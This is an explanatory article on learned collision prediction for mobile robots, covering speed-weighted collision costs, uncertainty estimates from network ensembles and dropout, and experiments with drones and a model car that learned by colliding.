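# Learned collision prediction and the choice of safer collisions in robot navigation

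## Why a robot may have to collide in order to learn

In learned collision prediction, a mobile robot records its sensor readings, the actions it took next and whether it hit anything. Engineers use these records to train a collision predictor, a model that estimates the probability of a collision from the robot's current sensor readings and a planned sequence of actions. The robot can then use this estimate to choose its path and speed, and where it cannot rule out a collision, it can try to make the impact gentle.

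A typical candidate for such a model is a small camera drone, released in an unfamiliar building and told to fly fast. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme for such drones, which were meant to fit through a window and fly at up to 20 metres per second without GPS or any link to an operator. DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) describes test flights in Florida in which the drones had to cross a wood, find the open door of a dark hangar and steer around obstacles inside. A safety pilot could take over by radio, but a few times the drone was flying too fast for the pilot to react, and more than once it flew straight into a tree or the side of the hangar. The teams kept spare aircraft in their tents, and metal screens protected the people on the course.

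Those teams adjusted their software by hand between flights. For a drone that learns from its own flights, the crashes would also have been training data of a kind that is hard to get any other way.

### The learning dilemma

A collision predictor has to tell dangerous situations from safe ones, so it needs examples of both. If it is trained only on flights without collisions, every example is labeled "no collision", and a model that returns zero for every image and every plan fits the data perfectly but is useless. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) point out in *Learning to Fly by Crashing* that people do not fly drones into obstacles they could have avoided, so recordings of human pilots contain no collisions. More recently, Han, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *DevGRU* that current camera-based navigation models handle narrow indoor spaces badly partly because their training data are mostly collision-free.

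A recording of a good run contains actions worth copying, but a recording of a collision shows only a region to avoid, not what the robot should have done instead. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore recommends using failures to lower the value that a robot assigns to a situation, and never as actions to imitate.

Collisions are easy to label, since an accelerometer or a contact switch detects when they happen. But a fast collision can wreck the robot or hurt a bystander, and a robot that has not yet learned to avoid obstacles is the most likely to hit them at speed. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, call this a dilemma because the robot must first experience collisions to learn how to avoid them.

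Roboticists use the term safe exploration for gathering the experience a robot needs to learn without causing unacceptable harm. For example, an operator might keep a new drone at walking pace until it has encountered most of the walls in a building. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that it is not acceptable for a robot to learn quickly by crashing repeatedly during training. However, how much harm is unacceptable depends on the machine, and researchers have balanced the need for experience against the risk of harm in quite different ways.

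Gandhi and colleagues put a cheap drone in a protective hull and deliberately flew it into objects 11,500 times. They could accept the crashes because a hull costs little to replace, but nobody could do the same with a heavy machine or in a corridor full of people. Han and colleagues trained a first model on collision-free runs, deployed it, and then reproduced the collisions it caused until collisions made up about half of their data. Others train in simulation, where a crash breaks nothing. The training procedure for a four-legged robot in *SEA-Nav* (2026) can return the robot to a state about two seconds before a collision so that it tries the same difficult spot again. But simulated rooms differ from real ones, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the difference to be largest in cluttered spaces, where the robot most needs to learn about collisions.

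Kahn and colleagues proposed that the robot begin with gentle collisions and speed up only as its predictor becomes more certain. This assumes that the robot can learn from a bump at walking pace what it would have learned from a crash at full speed. The assumption is reasonable for the appearance of obstacles, because a wall looks much the same at either speed, but not for stopping distance, which increases with speed.

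### Planning a short way ahead

A predictor only supplies a probability, so another part of the software has to choose the movement. In much of this work, that part is model predictive control (MPC). The controller compares several candidate action sequences over a short period ahead, picks the best, carries out only its first action, and then repeats the comparison with fresh sensor readings. For example, a delivery robot that meets a parked trolley might compare passing on the left, passing on the right and stopping. If left looks best, it takes the first step of that path and compares again once it can see a little further around the trolley.

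The planning horizon is the length of time over which the controller compares plans. If the delivery robot has a two-second horizon, the comparison leaves out a collision due in the third second. A path can therefore be free of collisions for the full two seconds and still end at top speed an arm's length from a wall. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) shows that a horizon as long as the robot's stopping time is enough when nothing else moves, but that no fixed horizon is enough in general among moving objects, because the robot may already be committed to a collision arbitrarily far in the future.

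At the end of that path, the robot is moving at top speed an arm's length from the wall. This is an inevitable collision state, meaning that every possible sequence of actions ends in a collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision. *Inevitable collision states*, the 2004 paper that introduced the concept, states that a robot should, for its own safety, never find itself in such a state. This principle is sound but hard to apply. LaValle notes that there is no practical way to determine accurately which states are inevitable collision states, and that the difficulty grows with momentum and clutter.

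### Braking distance and the blind corner

The distance a robot needs to stop is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is the deceleration its brakes can produce. A robot moving at 4 metres per second with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared needs 2 metres. Because stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, a robot going twice as fast needs four times the distance.

Suppose this robot approaches a blind corner in a corridor. Just past the turn, a stack of boxes blocks the whole width of the floor, so the robot can't swerve around it, and the wall hides the boxes until the robot is 1.5 metres away. The robot brakes as soon as they come into view but still hits them, because it needs 2 metres to stop. The collision became inevitable half a metre earlier, when the camera could show only wall and empty floor. A sharper camera or a faster computer would not have helped.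 To avoid the collision, the robot would have had to approach more slowly, swing wide enough to see around the corner sooner, or have some reason to expect an obstruction there.

The example is lenient because it leaves out the delay between seeing and braking and assumes the boxes don't move. If a cart were coming the other way along a corridor with no room to pass, stopping would not be enough. In Fraichard's analysis, the robot brakes and then reverses until it matches the speed of the oncoming object, which takes more room than stopping.

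### Hand-written rules and learned safety constraints

A robot can respond to the corner by slowing down. *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) describes a robot that slows from 4 metres per second to 1 as it nears a blind turn, because it must always be able to make an emergency stop within space it has already seen to be free. An engineer wrote this safety rule in advance. Similar rules are old and still in use. Fraichard describes museum tour-guide robots whose software allowed only velocities from which the robot could stop before hitting an object. The aerial robots in *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) commit to a new plan only if it ends in a backup manoeuvre that leads to a safe state, and *SCOPE* (2026) discusses planners that require a robot to observe a region before moving through it.

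An engineer can read such a rule and check whether the robot obeys it. But the rule treats every hidden patch of floor as blocked, although most corridors continue unobstructed around the corner. Such caution is even more of a problem in crowds. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observe that a robot which strictly avoids every inevitable collision state among many people has to stop and wait too often. They propose that it accept a certain probability of collision instead.

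A robot that accepts some probability of collision needs a way to estimate it. A learned safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that depends on a model trained from data. For example, a robot with long experience of office corridors might take a corner at any speed for which it predicts a chance of collision below one in a hundred. Richter and colleagues built their planner on a related idea, using the learned probability instead of the stopping rule where the robot has relevant experience. However, a predictor trained in corridors will also produce a probability in a workshop or a wood, where the robot has no such experience and the estimate may have little relation to the actual risk.

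In practice, systems mix the two approaches. The drone in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) infers from demonstrations where it may fly, while a hand-written check ensures that it can see any doubtful spot in time to brake. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules to keep a physical robot safe while it learns by practice.

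### Fewer collisions and milder collisions

"Safer" can describe the robot's training, its later use, or the collisions it does have. People often treat these as the same, but a method may improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Some work aims only to reduce collisions during training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) states that its method changes how safely a robot learns a behaviour but not what the finished behaviour can be. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), several methods train entirely inside a learned simulator, so they have no unsafe moments in the real world during training. Their performance after training is measured separately.

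Customers and pedestrians would care about fewer collisions in use, which careful training does not guarantee. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) separates methods that build safety into the learning process from filters that correct unsafe commands while the robot is working. The first kind gives assurances about behaviour over a whole distribution of situations, but not that the robot will respect its limits at each moment. Avoiding collisions in training can even conflict with avoiding them in use, because a robot that hardly ever collided in training has few collisions to learn from and may predict them worse. Gandhi and colleagues had a drone crash thousands of times to provide training data for reducing later crashes.

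Severity is the harm a collision does if it happens, which is distinct from how likely the collision is. When the robot at the blind corner reaches the boxes, it still needs another half metre to stop. Half a metre is its braking distance from 2 metres per second, so it hits them at that speed. Braking has halved the impact speed from 4 metres per second, but this improvement would not be visible in a count of collisions.

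Counts can also mislead in the other direction. If a warehouse robot has ten slow bumps and one fast crash in a month, a software change that removes only the bumps cuts its collisions from eleven to one but prevents hardly any harm. Turning the crash into another slow bump would prevent most of the harm without changing the count. Fraichard similarly allows for size when he remarks that a Roomba bumping into a pet or a piece of furniture is no big deal.

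A hand-written rule can also address how a collision happens. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, start from the position that a robot with a limited view, among objects whose movements it cannot foresee, can never be guaranteed to avoid all collisions. They guarantee a weaker property, "passive motion safety", which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. If every moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions. A cyclist who doesn't follow it can still ride into the stationary robot and be hurt, so being at rest limits only the robot's contribution to the harm.

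### Evidence for each aim

A planner's choice of movement can be derived mathematically from its collision probabilities and penalties. If the penalty for a collision rises with speed, for example, the planner will favor slower impacts. But only trials can show whether the probabilities are accurate.

Experiments on real robots provide the most direct evidence on the learning dilemma because they can record how many collisions happen in training and how fast each one is. They tend to be small, because every trial takes time and some trials break the robot. Simulation studies can run far more trials and follow a robot from its first collision to its finished behaviour, but they only show that a robot avoids simulated harm. *SafeExplorer* acknowledges this limitation of its own results, which concern falls by a simulated robot.

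Comparisons with hand-written rules mainly provide evidence about collisions while a robot is in use. They are informative only if they include speed or progress as well as collisions, since a robot that never moves will never drive into anything. Injury measurements relate a robot's speed and mass to the effect on a human body, so they provide evidence only about how severe collisions are, not how often they happen.

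Records of deployed vehicles and robots come closest to measuring safety in use, but they reflect the whole system and the traffic around it, so it is hard to tell how much the collision predictor helped or hurt. A good record may not even be due to the robot. Fraichard reviewed tour-guide robots that had worked among museum crowds for long periods without any noticeable collision problem, although each violated at least one of his criteria for safe motion. He conjectured, admitting the idea was provocative, that the visitors had been avoiding the robots.

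## How a speed-weighted collision cost leads to gentler impacts

Kahn and colleagues wanted their robots to have only gentle collisions while learning. Their planner computes a cost for each candidate plan and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. The penalty for a collision grows with the robot's speed, and the estimated probability of a collision grows with the model's uncertainty. In an unfamiliar place, the lowest-cost plan is therefore usually a slow one, even though the researchers wrote no rule about when to slow down.

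### From recorded runs to a collision score

For training, Kahn and colleagues cut recordings of earlier runs into pieces as long as the planning horizon. Each piece contains the camera image at its start, the actions that followed, and a label of 1 if the robot hit something during those actions or 0 if it did not. Their real drone planned 1.5 seconds ahead, so a label of 1 meant a collision within 1.5 seconds. Switches on the front of their radio-controlled car detected collisions automatically. To protect the drone, a human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software counted each takeover as a collision.

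A scrape at walking pace and a crash at full speed both get the label 1, so the network learns only whether a collision happens, not how hard the robot hits. The engineers account for severity later, with a formula they wrote.

The collision predictor is a small neural network with two layers of 40 units. It takes the image (16 by 16 pixels for the drone) and a planned sequence of actions, and returns a single score. The logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) converts this score into a collision probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what happened. If the network predicts a 5% chance of collision, the loss is about 3.0 if the robot crashes and about 0.05 if it passes safely.

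Yes-or-no labels don't record how close the robot came to an obstacle, since a pass at two metres and a miss by a centimetre both count as 0. In *MonoMPC*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025) instead train their network to predict the clearance along a plan. They argue that clearance is easier to learn than a collision probability because the training values are easy to obtain. Their planner then minimises the estimated risk that the clearance will be smaller than the robot's radius.

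### The cost of a plan

A robot that knew the position of every obstacle could add a penalty to each plan that hits one and nothing to the others. A robot in an unknown building cannot sort its plans this way, so Kahn and colleagues multiply the penalty by the predicted probability of a collision:

cost = task cost + P × λ × v²

P is the probability that the plan leads to a collision within the horizon, v is the robot's speed at the end of the plan, and λ is a weight that the engineer chooses. The task cost measures how poorly the plan performs the robot's task, for example how far the robot's speed is from the desired speed. Every candidate plan in these experiments had a constant speed, so v was also the planned speed at any earlier impact.

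The planner can reduce the collision term by choosing a plan with a smaller P or a smaller v. Halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, as it does braking distance and kinetic energy. Whether injuries also grow with the square of speed is an empirical question.

The planner can choose a gentle impact only if its candidates include slow plans. The drone's candidates were 190 straight lines at various angles and speeds, and the car's were 49 curves at various steering angles and speeds. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) also uses a collision predictor to score a drone's candidate paths, but all 256 have the same forward speed, so multiplying the collision probability by forward speed squared would not change their order. That drone can look for a gap between the trees, but it cannot choose a slower plan if there is no gap.

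The cost in *MonoMPC* penalizes large control inputs by the same amount whether the path is clear or blocked. The cost has no term that penalizes a fast collision more than a slow one.

### Measuring disagreement between networks

A trained network returns a score for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. To estimate how uncertain a score is, Kahn and colleagues used the disagreement among an ensemble of networks. They rejected training the network to output its own margin of error, because such a network learns how noisy the recorded data are and may still give a small margin for a scene unlike any in its training data.

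Bootstrapping gives each network in the ensemble its own dataset. The software draws pieces of the recordings at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some pieces then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. Each network also starts from its own random weights. The simulated drone used 50 networks, but the real robots used only five because they had to decide in real time.

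Suppose the recordings contain thousands of pieces showing a plain corridor and only two showing a glass door. Every network has trained on many corridor pieces, so their scores for a corridor will be close. About one network in seven has never trained on the glass door, and its score for the door may differ from the others. With only five networks, though, there is almost an even chance that all of them have trained on the door, in which case they may disagree very little. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a small ensemble often gives inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

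If the robot meets a spiral staircase that appears in none of the recordings, resampling alone cannot make the networks' predictions differ. Any difference has to come mainly from the networks' different starting weights, which can lead them to extrapolate differently.

The researchers added dropout to get more varied scores from a small number of networks. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units each time it computes a score. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop a network from fitting its examples too closely. If they leave it on afterwards, the same network gives a slightly different score each time, and the spread of these scores is a measure of uncertainty that takes little computation. On the real robots, dropout switched off 5% of the units, or about two in each layer of 40. In a later simulation, Lütjens, Everett and How ran each of five networks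 20 times with dropout, and the 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on average (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, 2018).

The planner takes the mean and the standard deviation of all the scores and computes the risk-averse collision probability:

P = L(mean + k × standard deviation)

The engineer sets k to zero or a positive number. With k = 0 the planner ignores the uncertainty, and with a larger k it treats disagreement more like evidence of an obstacle.

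### Why the uncertainty goes inside the logistic function

Converting the scores into probabilities before measuring their spread can shrink large differences to tiny ones, because the logistic function is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1.

For example, suppose one network scores a plan −9 and another scores it −3. The mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 3. With k = 2, adding the uncertainty before the conversion gives L(−6 + 6), which is 0.5. If the planner converted first, the two probabilities would be 0.0001 and 0.047. Their mean plus two standard deviations is only 0.07, although the networks disagree just as much. The same flattening happens near 1, but it matters less because the planner already treats the plan as dangerous.

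Lütjens and colleagues, who extended the method to a simulated robot among moving obstacles, compute the variance from the probabilities, so this flattening can affect their estimate. The estimate still worked in a simple test. They trained networks only with obstacles on the robot's right, and the variance rose when an obstacle appeared on the left.

### The training loop

The robot drives several runs with the current predictor in its planner, and the software adds the recordings to all the earlier ones. It then draws new datasets, retrains the ensemble and sends the robot out again. The early runs should be slow because the networks disagree about almost everything. As recordings accumulate, the networks should agree more often, P should fall for safe plans, and the planner should choose higher speeds.

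This sequence depends on the measured uncertainty shrinking as data accumulate, and with dropout it may not. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that the spread from dropout stays the same when the whole dataset is duplicated any number of times. The paper calls this proof "somewhat contrived", because new runs are never exact copies of old ones, but a robot that drives the same corridor every day gathers nearly duplicate data. If dropout keeps the standard deviation from falling, the robot will keep driving slowly in a corridor it has already learned.

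Kahn and colleagues also warn that a robot with overly pessimistic estimates would be "perpetually scared" and never perform its task well.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented scores, and it squares the task cost to keep the algebra simple. A robot should drive at 1.6 metres per second, and the engineer has set λ to 10. The cost of driving at speed v is then

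(1.6 − v)² + 10 × P × v²

If P does not depend on v, setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal speed, v = 1.6/(1 + 10P). The table uses k = 2.

| Situation | Mean score | Standard deviation | P | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree that a collision is unlikely | −3 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.09 m/s |
| Same mean, but the networks disagree | −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 m/s |
| Same place after more training | −5 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.36 m/s |
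| Collision certain | | | 1 | 0.15 m/s |

In the first two rows the networks' average prediction is the same, and their disagreement alone cuts the speed to a quarter. The last row shows that the robot does not stop even when a collision is certain, because stopping would mean abandoning its task. It hits the obstacle at 0.15 metres per second, less than a tenth of the desired speed.

Kahn and colleagues did not square the task cost in their own experiments, which makes the change of speed more abrupt. With the same λ, the robot would drive at the full 1.6 metres per second as long as P stayed below 1/32, or about 3%. Above that, the lowest-cost speed would be 1/(20P), which is 1.05 metres per second for the first row and 0.10 for the second. An error of a few percentage points in P therefore matters most close to the threshold.

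### When every plan ends in a collision

The speed-weighted penalty differs most from other designs when the robot can no longer avoid an impact. Suppose the robot in the example has only two plans left, and it would hit a wall at 0.3 metres per second under one and at 1.5 metres per second under the other.

| Planner | Cost at 0.3 m/s | Cost at 1.5 m/s | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit: P must be below 1% | not permitted | not permitted | none |
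| Fixed penalty of 100 for a collision | 1.69 + 100 | 0.01 + 100 | 1.5 m/s |
| Speed-weighted penalty, λ = 10 | 1.69 + 0.9 | 0.01 + 22.5 | 0.3 m/s |

Control engineers call the hard limit a chance constraint. It rules out both plans, so the planner cannot use it to rank them. Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem in *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, for a car near a cyclist whose movements are uncertain. An engineer can add a fallback such as full braking, which would be the right choice in the example, but Brüdigam and colleagues point out that standard fallbacks do not guarantee the safest solution still available. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) has fallbacks for the related case in which the planner finds no solution in time. One uses the last unfinished solution if it violates the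 limits by no more than a set tolerance. If every path runs into the wall, that check is likely to reject them all.

Brüdigam and colleagues propose dropping the limit and choosing the movement with the lowest collision probability at the next step. If several movements tie, their planner chooses among them based on other aims, such as following the intended path or saving energy. This works well when some movements are safer than others. At the wall, every plan has a collision probability of 1, so the planner chooses based on the other aims alone and may well pick the faster impact.

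A fixed penalty has the same weakness, however large it is. The penalty of 100 appears in both columns of the table, so it cancels out and only the task cost differs. The faster crash has the lower task cost because it is closer to the desired speed. Fixed penalties are common in planners, including the one by Richter and colleagues.

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the same argument for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Their collision penalty has a fixed part and a part proportional to speed squared. They write that without the speed part, the car would not slow down when it could not avoid the accident.

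Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, compared the two kinds of penalty. In a driving simulator, they trained two controllers that could brake and steer, using scenarios with at most 1.5 seconds left before impact. One controller received a penalty of 1 for each person involved in a collision. The other received a penalty based on published estimates of injury risk at the speed of the impact. The baseline was a car that only braked in a straight line.

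With half a second left at 20 metres per second, the probability of severe injury to a pedestrian was 5.4% with straight braking, 2.5% with the fixed penalty and 1.1% with the injury-weighted one. For people inside the cars, the probabilities in the same scenario were 0.37%, 0.47% and 0.001%. At 30 metres per second, however, the fixed penalty did better for pedestrians than the injury-weighted one, with 2.9% against 3.5%. There was only one controller of each kind, so chance differences in training could explain that reversal, as well as some of the results that favour the injury-weighted penalty. The percentages also cover scenarios in which the car avoided everyone, so they reflect both how often collisions happened and how severe they were.

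The severity of a collision depends on where the vehicle is hit as well as on speed. Shang and Eskandarian (2022), in *Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Using Model Predictive Control*, also consider emergencies that may leave no collision-free plan. Their cost function lets an engineer mark one part of the vehicle for extra protection, such as the door beside a passenger. In simulation, this reduced collisions at the marked part by 43%. The formula λv² cannot represent that preference because it penalizes impacts to the bumper and the door equally at the same speed.

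### More collisions, but gentler ones

Because the penalty multiplies probability by speed squared, the planner may choose a more probable collision if it is slow enough. Suppose one plan in the worked example has a 20% chance of a collision at 1.5 metres per second, and another has a 50% chance at 0.5 metres per second. The total costs are 4.51 and 2.46, so the planner picks the slower plan even though it is more likely to end in a collision. With a fixed penalty of 10, the costs would be 2.01 and 6.21, and the planner would pick the faster plan.

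Whether more frequent but gentler collisions are acceptable depends on the robot and its surroundings. An extra bump at half a metre per second does no harm when a plastic drone is flying in an empty room, but a hospital robot that bumps into patients more often might be unacceptable even if nobody is hurt.

### Speed, distance and the weight of the task

The formula for the lowest-cost speed treated P as constant, but P depends on speed because a faster plan covers more ground before the horizon ends. A drone that plans 1.5 seconds ahead covers 2.4 metres at 1.6 metres per second, but only 0.4 metres at 0.27. If there is a wall 2 metres ahead, an accurate predictor gives a P near 1 for speeds above 1.33 metres per second and near 0 for lower speeds. The lowest-cost speed is then just below 1.33. Half a second later the wall is 1.33 metres away, and the same reasoning gives a speed of 0.89.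 The drone slows by a third at each step and approaches the wall without touching it.

So the link between P and speed usually makes the robot slow down more, and in this case it avoids the collision. But the calculation assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly, and a heavy vehicle with a short horizon may start braking too late. The predictor also has to make predictions for speeds that the robot has hardly tried. After weeks of slow driving, the recordings contain no fast approaches, so every prediction about a fast plan is an extrapolation.

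A strong task term can also outweigh the penalty. In the worked example, when a collision is certain, the impact speed is 1.6/(1 + λ) metres per second. This gives 0.15 with λ = 10, 0.8 with λ = 1, and 1.45, close to full speed, with λ = 0.1. The impact speed also grows in proportion to the desired speed. A drone with a desired speed of 20 metres per second, the target of the DARPA programme, would hit the wall at 1.8 metres per second with λ = 10 and at 10 with λ = 1.

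The constants that Chae and colleagues chose show how easily this can happen. Their fixed penalty is 100, and the speed part is 0.01 × v², which adds less than 3 at 60 km/h. Once a collision is certain, only the speed part can make braking worthwhile. But braking also adds a penalty of at least 0.1 for each metre per second of speed lost, to prevent the car from braking too early. Below about 5 metres per second, this braking penalty is larger than the reduction in the collision penalty, so the car would get a lower total penalty by hitting the pedestrian at 5 metres per second than by braking further. In the simulated collisions they examined, the car had braked fully, so the problem may not have affected their results. It would still be a reason to check such constants before using them on a road.

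### People who move

The v in the penalty is the robot's own speed, but the force of an impact depends on how fast the robot and whatever it hits approach each other. If a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second and a person walking at 1.4 head straight towards each other, they collide at 1.7 metres per second, but the penalty uses only the robot's 0.3.

Slowing down can even make an impact harder. If a person walking at 1.4 m/s bumps into the back of a robot moving at 1.2 m/s in the same direction, the impact speed is 0.2 m/s. If the robot suddenly slows to 0.2 m/s before the bump, its penalty falls to a thirty-sixth, but the impact speed rises to 1.2 m/s. An engineer could replace the robot's speed v in the penalty with the relative speed, but the robot would then have to estimate how everyone around it is moving, including people behind it, outside its camera's view.

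Lütjens and colleagues removed the speed multiplier because, they argue, stopping or slowing is "not always safe", for example on a highway or near someone who is trying to cause a collision. Their planner uses a weighted sum of the predicted collision probability, its variance and the time to the goal, and it steers away from uncertain obstacles. When a collision is inevitable, the planner has the same weakness as a fixed penalty, because its cost does not favor a slow impact over a fast one. They accepted this weakness so that the robot would not stop in front of traffic.

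Another response is to divide responsibility for avoiding collisions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines a safety property that requires the robot to avoid collisions only with obstacles in its field of view. Anything approaching from outside that field must avoid interfering with the robot. This division makes it possible to prove the property for a robot with a single forward camera, but the property does not protect the robot from a distracted driver approaching from behind.

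### When the networks are wrong and agree

The slowing depends entirely on P. If all the networks give a dangerous plan a low collision score, the planner multiplies the penalty by almost zero. Suppose the robot heads for a glass wall that is barely visible to its camera, and the networks return a mean score of −8 with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 2, P is 0.0025 and the optimal speed is 1.56 metres per second, almost the full desired speed. Raising λ from 10 to 100 would reduce it only to 1.28. This may help explain why, in the simulations by Kahn and colleagues, a larger λ without the uncertainty term did not reduce collisions during training.

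There are theoretical reasons to expect such errors. The network in the 2017 experiments uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers made of such units almost always give highly confident predictions for inputs far from their training data. An ensemble helps only if its members confidently predict different outcomes for the same input.

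Dropout may add little protection here. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) suggests this is because dropout makes only small changes around a single trained network, whereas bootstrapping trains several. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks with two layers of 32 units, close in size to those of the 2017 robots, to fit a curve with the data from the middle of its range left out. Two standard statistical methods became much less certain inside the gap, as they should, but the spread from dropout stayed about the same everywhere. When the researchers combined several dropout networks with different starting weights, the uncertainty did grow in the gap, which supports using an ensemble as well. The tests used simple curves rather than camera images, and the researchers call for more experiments before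 anyone rejects dropout entirely.

Sharma and colleagues addressed a related problem in their clearance predictor. They found that a network trained to output a variance can be overconfident or too cautious, because the recordings contain no true value for the variance. They therefore also trained the network on whether its predicted clearances correctly classified each recorded plan as safe or unsafe. This should improve the variance in scenes like the recorded ones, but it doesn't directly check the variance in very different scenes.

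*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the 2017 paper, is the closest test of the 2017 approach on a real robot. The researchers trained collision predictors on about 53,000 short movements of a radio-controlled car in one building and tested them on about 29,000 recorded in another. The software requested human help whenever the predicted time to a collision, minus an allowance for uncertainty, fell below two seconds, and the researchers assumed that the human would always prevent the crash. If the car drove itself 90% of the time, a bootstrapped ensemble caught 65% of impending crashes, a dropout network 57% and a single ordinary network 51%. If it drove itself only half the time, the ensemble caught 90%, the ordinary network 85% and the dropout network 82%.

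The researchers then added a second network that redraws each unfamiliar image to resemble the training images before the predictor scores it. This raised the ensemble's figure to 91% at half autonomy but lowered it slightly, to 64%, at 90% autonomy. They say they know of no method that guarantees a correct response to unfamiliar camera images. Failing to predict a crash in this test meant not calling for help, but in a planner with a speed-weighted cost, the same mistake would leave the robot driving at close to its full desired speed.

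## Experiments with robots that learned by colliding

Kahn and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone, a real drone and a model car. They trained each robot with and without the uncertainty term (k = 0), then compared its crashes during training and how well it performed its task afterward. The planner kept the speed-weighted penalty in both cases, so the experiments show what the uncertainty term adds to that penalty, but not how a speed-weighted penalty compares with a fixed one.

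| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Planning horizon | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Rounds of training | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Runs per round | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Experiments per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Values of k | 0 and several larger values | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| What counted as a collision | contact in the simulator | takeover by the pilot | contact with a switch |

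### The simulated drone

The simulated drone had to fly forward past a single obstacle, a cylinder 40 centimetres across. It made 400 flights in each experiment, and the researchers repeated every setting five times with different random starting conditions.

In simulation, setting k = 0 removed the uncertainty term. The drone then came close to its desired speed by the end of training, but it had fast crashes along the way. With a larger k, its crashes during training were fewer and slower.

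However, the larger k was, the more rounds the drone needed to approach the desired speed, and with the largest values it never reached the best performance within the 20 rounds. An engineer can therefore use k to balance safety during training against training time.

### Two control tests

Any change that slows a drone down makes its crashes gentler, so Kahn and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty estimate gave the planner useful information or only made the drone fly more cautiously. They replaced the uncertainty term with a constant, which raised every plan's collision score by the same amount wherever the drone was.

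Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced task performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer but task performance much worse. This is expected from the logistic function, because adding 100 to a score of −50 gives a collision probability of practically 1, so the planner treats even a flight through open space as a certain crash. Disagreement between networks raises the score mainly where the drone lacks experience, so it can still fly faster elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the uncertainty estimate reflected the drone's surroundings.

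The test supports that conclusion but leaves room for doubt. Safety changed only between constants of 10 and 100, and the researchers tried no values in between, where a better compromise might lie. They also kept each constant the same for all 20 rounds, although the networks should disagree less as they are trained on more data. A drone that flew slowly everywhere in the first rounds and faster everywhere later might have done just as well. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to test lowering the constant on a fixed schedule.

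Kahn and colleagues tried increasing λ, the weight on the collision penalty, with k = 0. This did not reduce crashes during training and had no significant effect on final task performance.

### The real drone

The real drone, a small consumer quadcopter called the Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle in a room. A human pilot first recorded six flights, two of which ended in crashes, and the researchers started every experiment with these same recordings. The drone then made five flights from each of four starting positions in every round.

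In one sequence the researchers show, the drone flew slowly in the first round and avoided the obstacle, flew faster in the second and hit it, and got past it at high speed in the third. The method aims for this progress, although here the collision came after the drone had already sped up.

Over the five experiments with each setting, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with k = 2 than with k = 0, especially at higher speeds. But with k = 2 it took longer to approach the desired speed of 1.6 metres per second and had still not reached it when training ended. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, or that the planner may have settled into flying slowly because its cost function does not reward exploration. They propose adding cautious exploration to address the second problem.

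The collision figures for this drone count the pilot's takeovers as collisions, so the "crash speeds" in the results are not necessarily speeds at which the drone hit anything. Some of the interrupted flights might have missed the obstacle. The pilot also has less time to decide when a drone is flying fast, and may take over sooner than with a slow one. If so, the count would exaggerate how much safer the slower drone was.

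### The model car

The car gives more direct evidence about impacts because the researchers let it collide at full speed. It was a tenth the size of a real car, carried a webcam, and had to drive at 1.2 metres per second in any direction along a track with an obstacle and side walls. It started without human demonstrations. Each run ended when the car hit something or after five seconds, so an experiment of 200 runs took about 15 minutes of driving.

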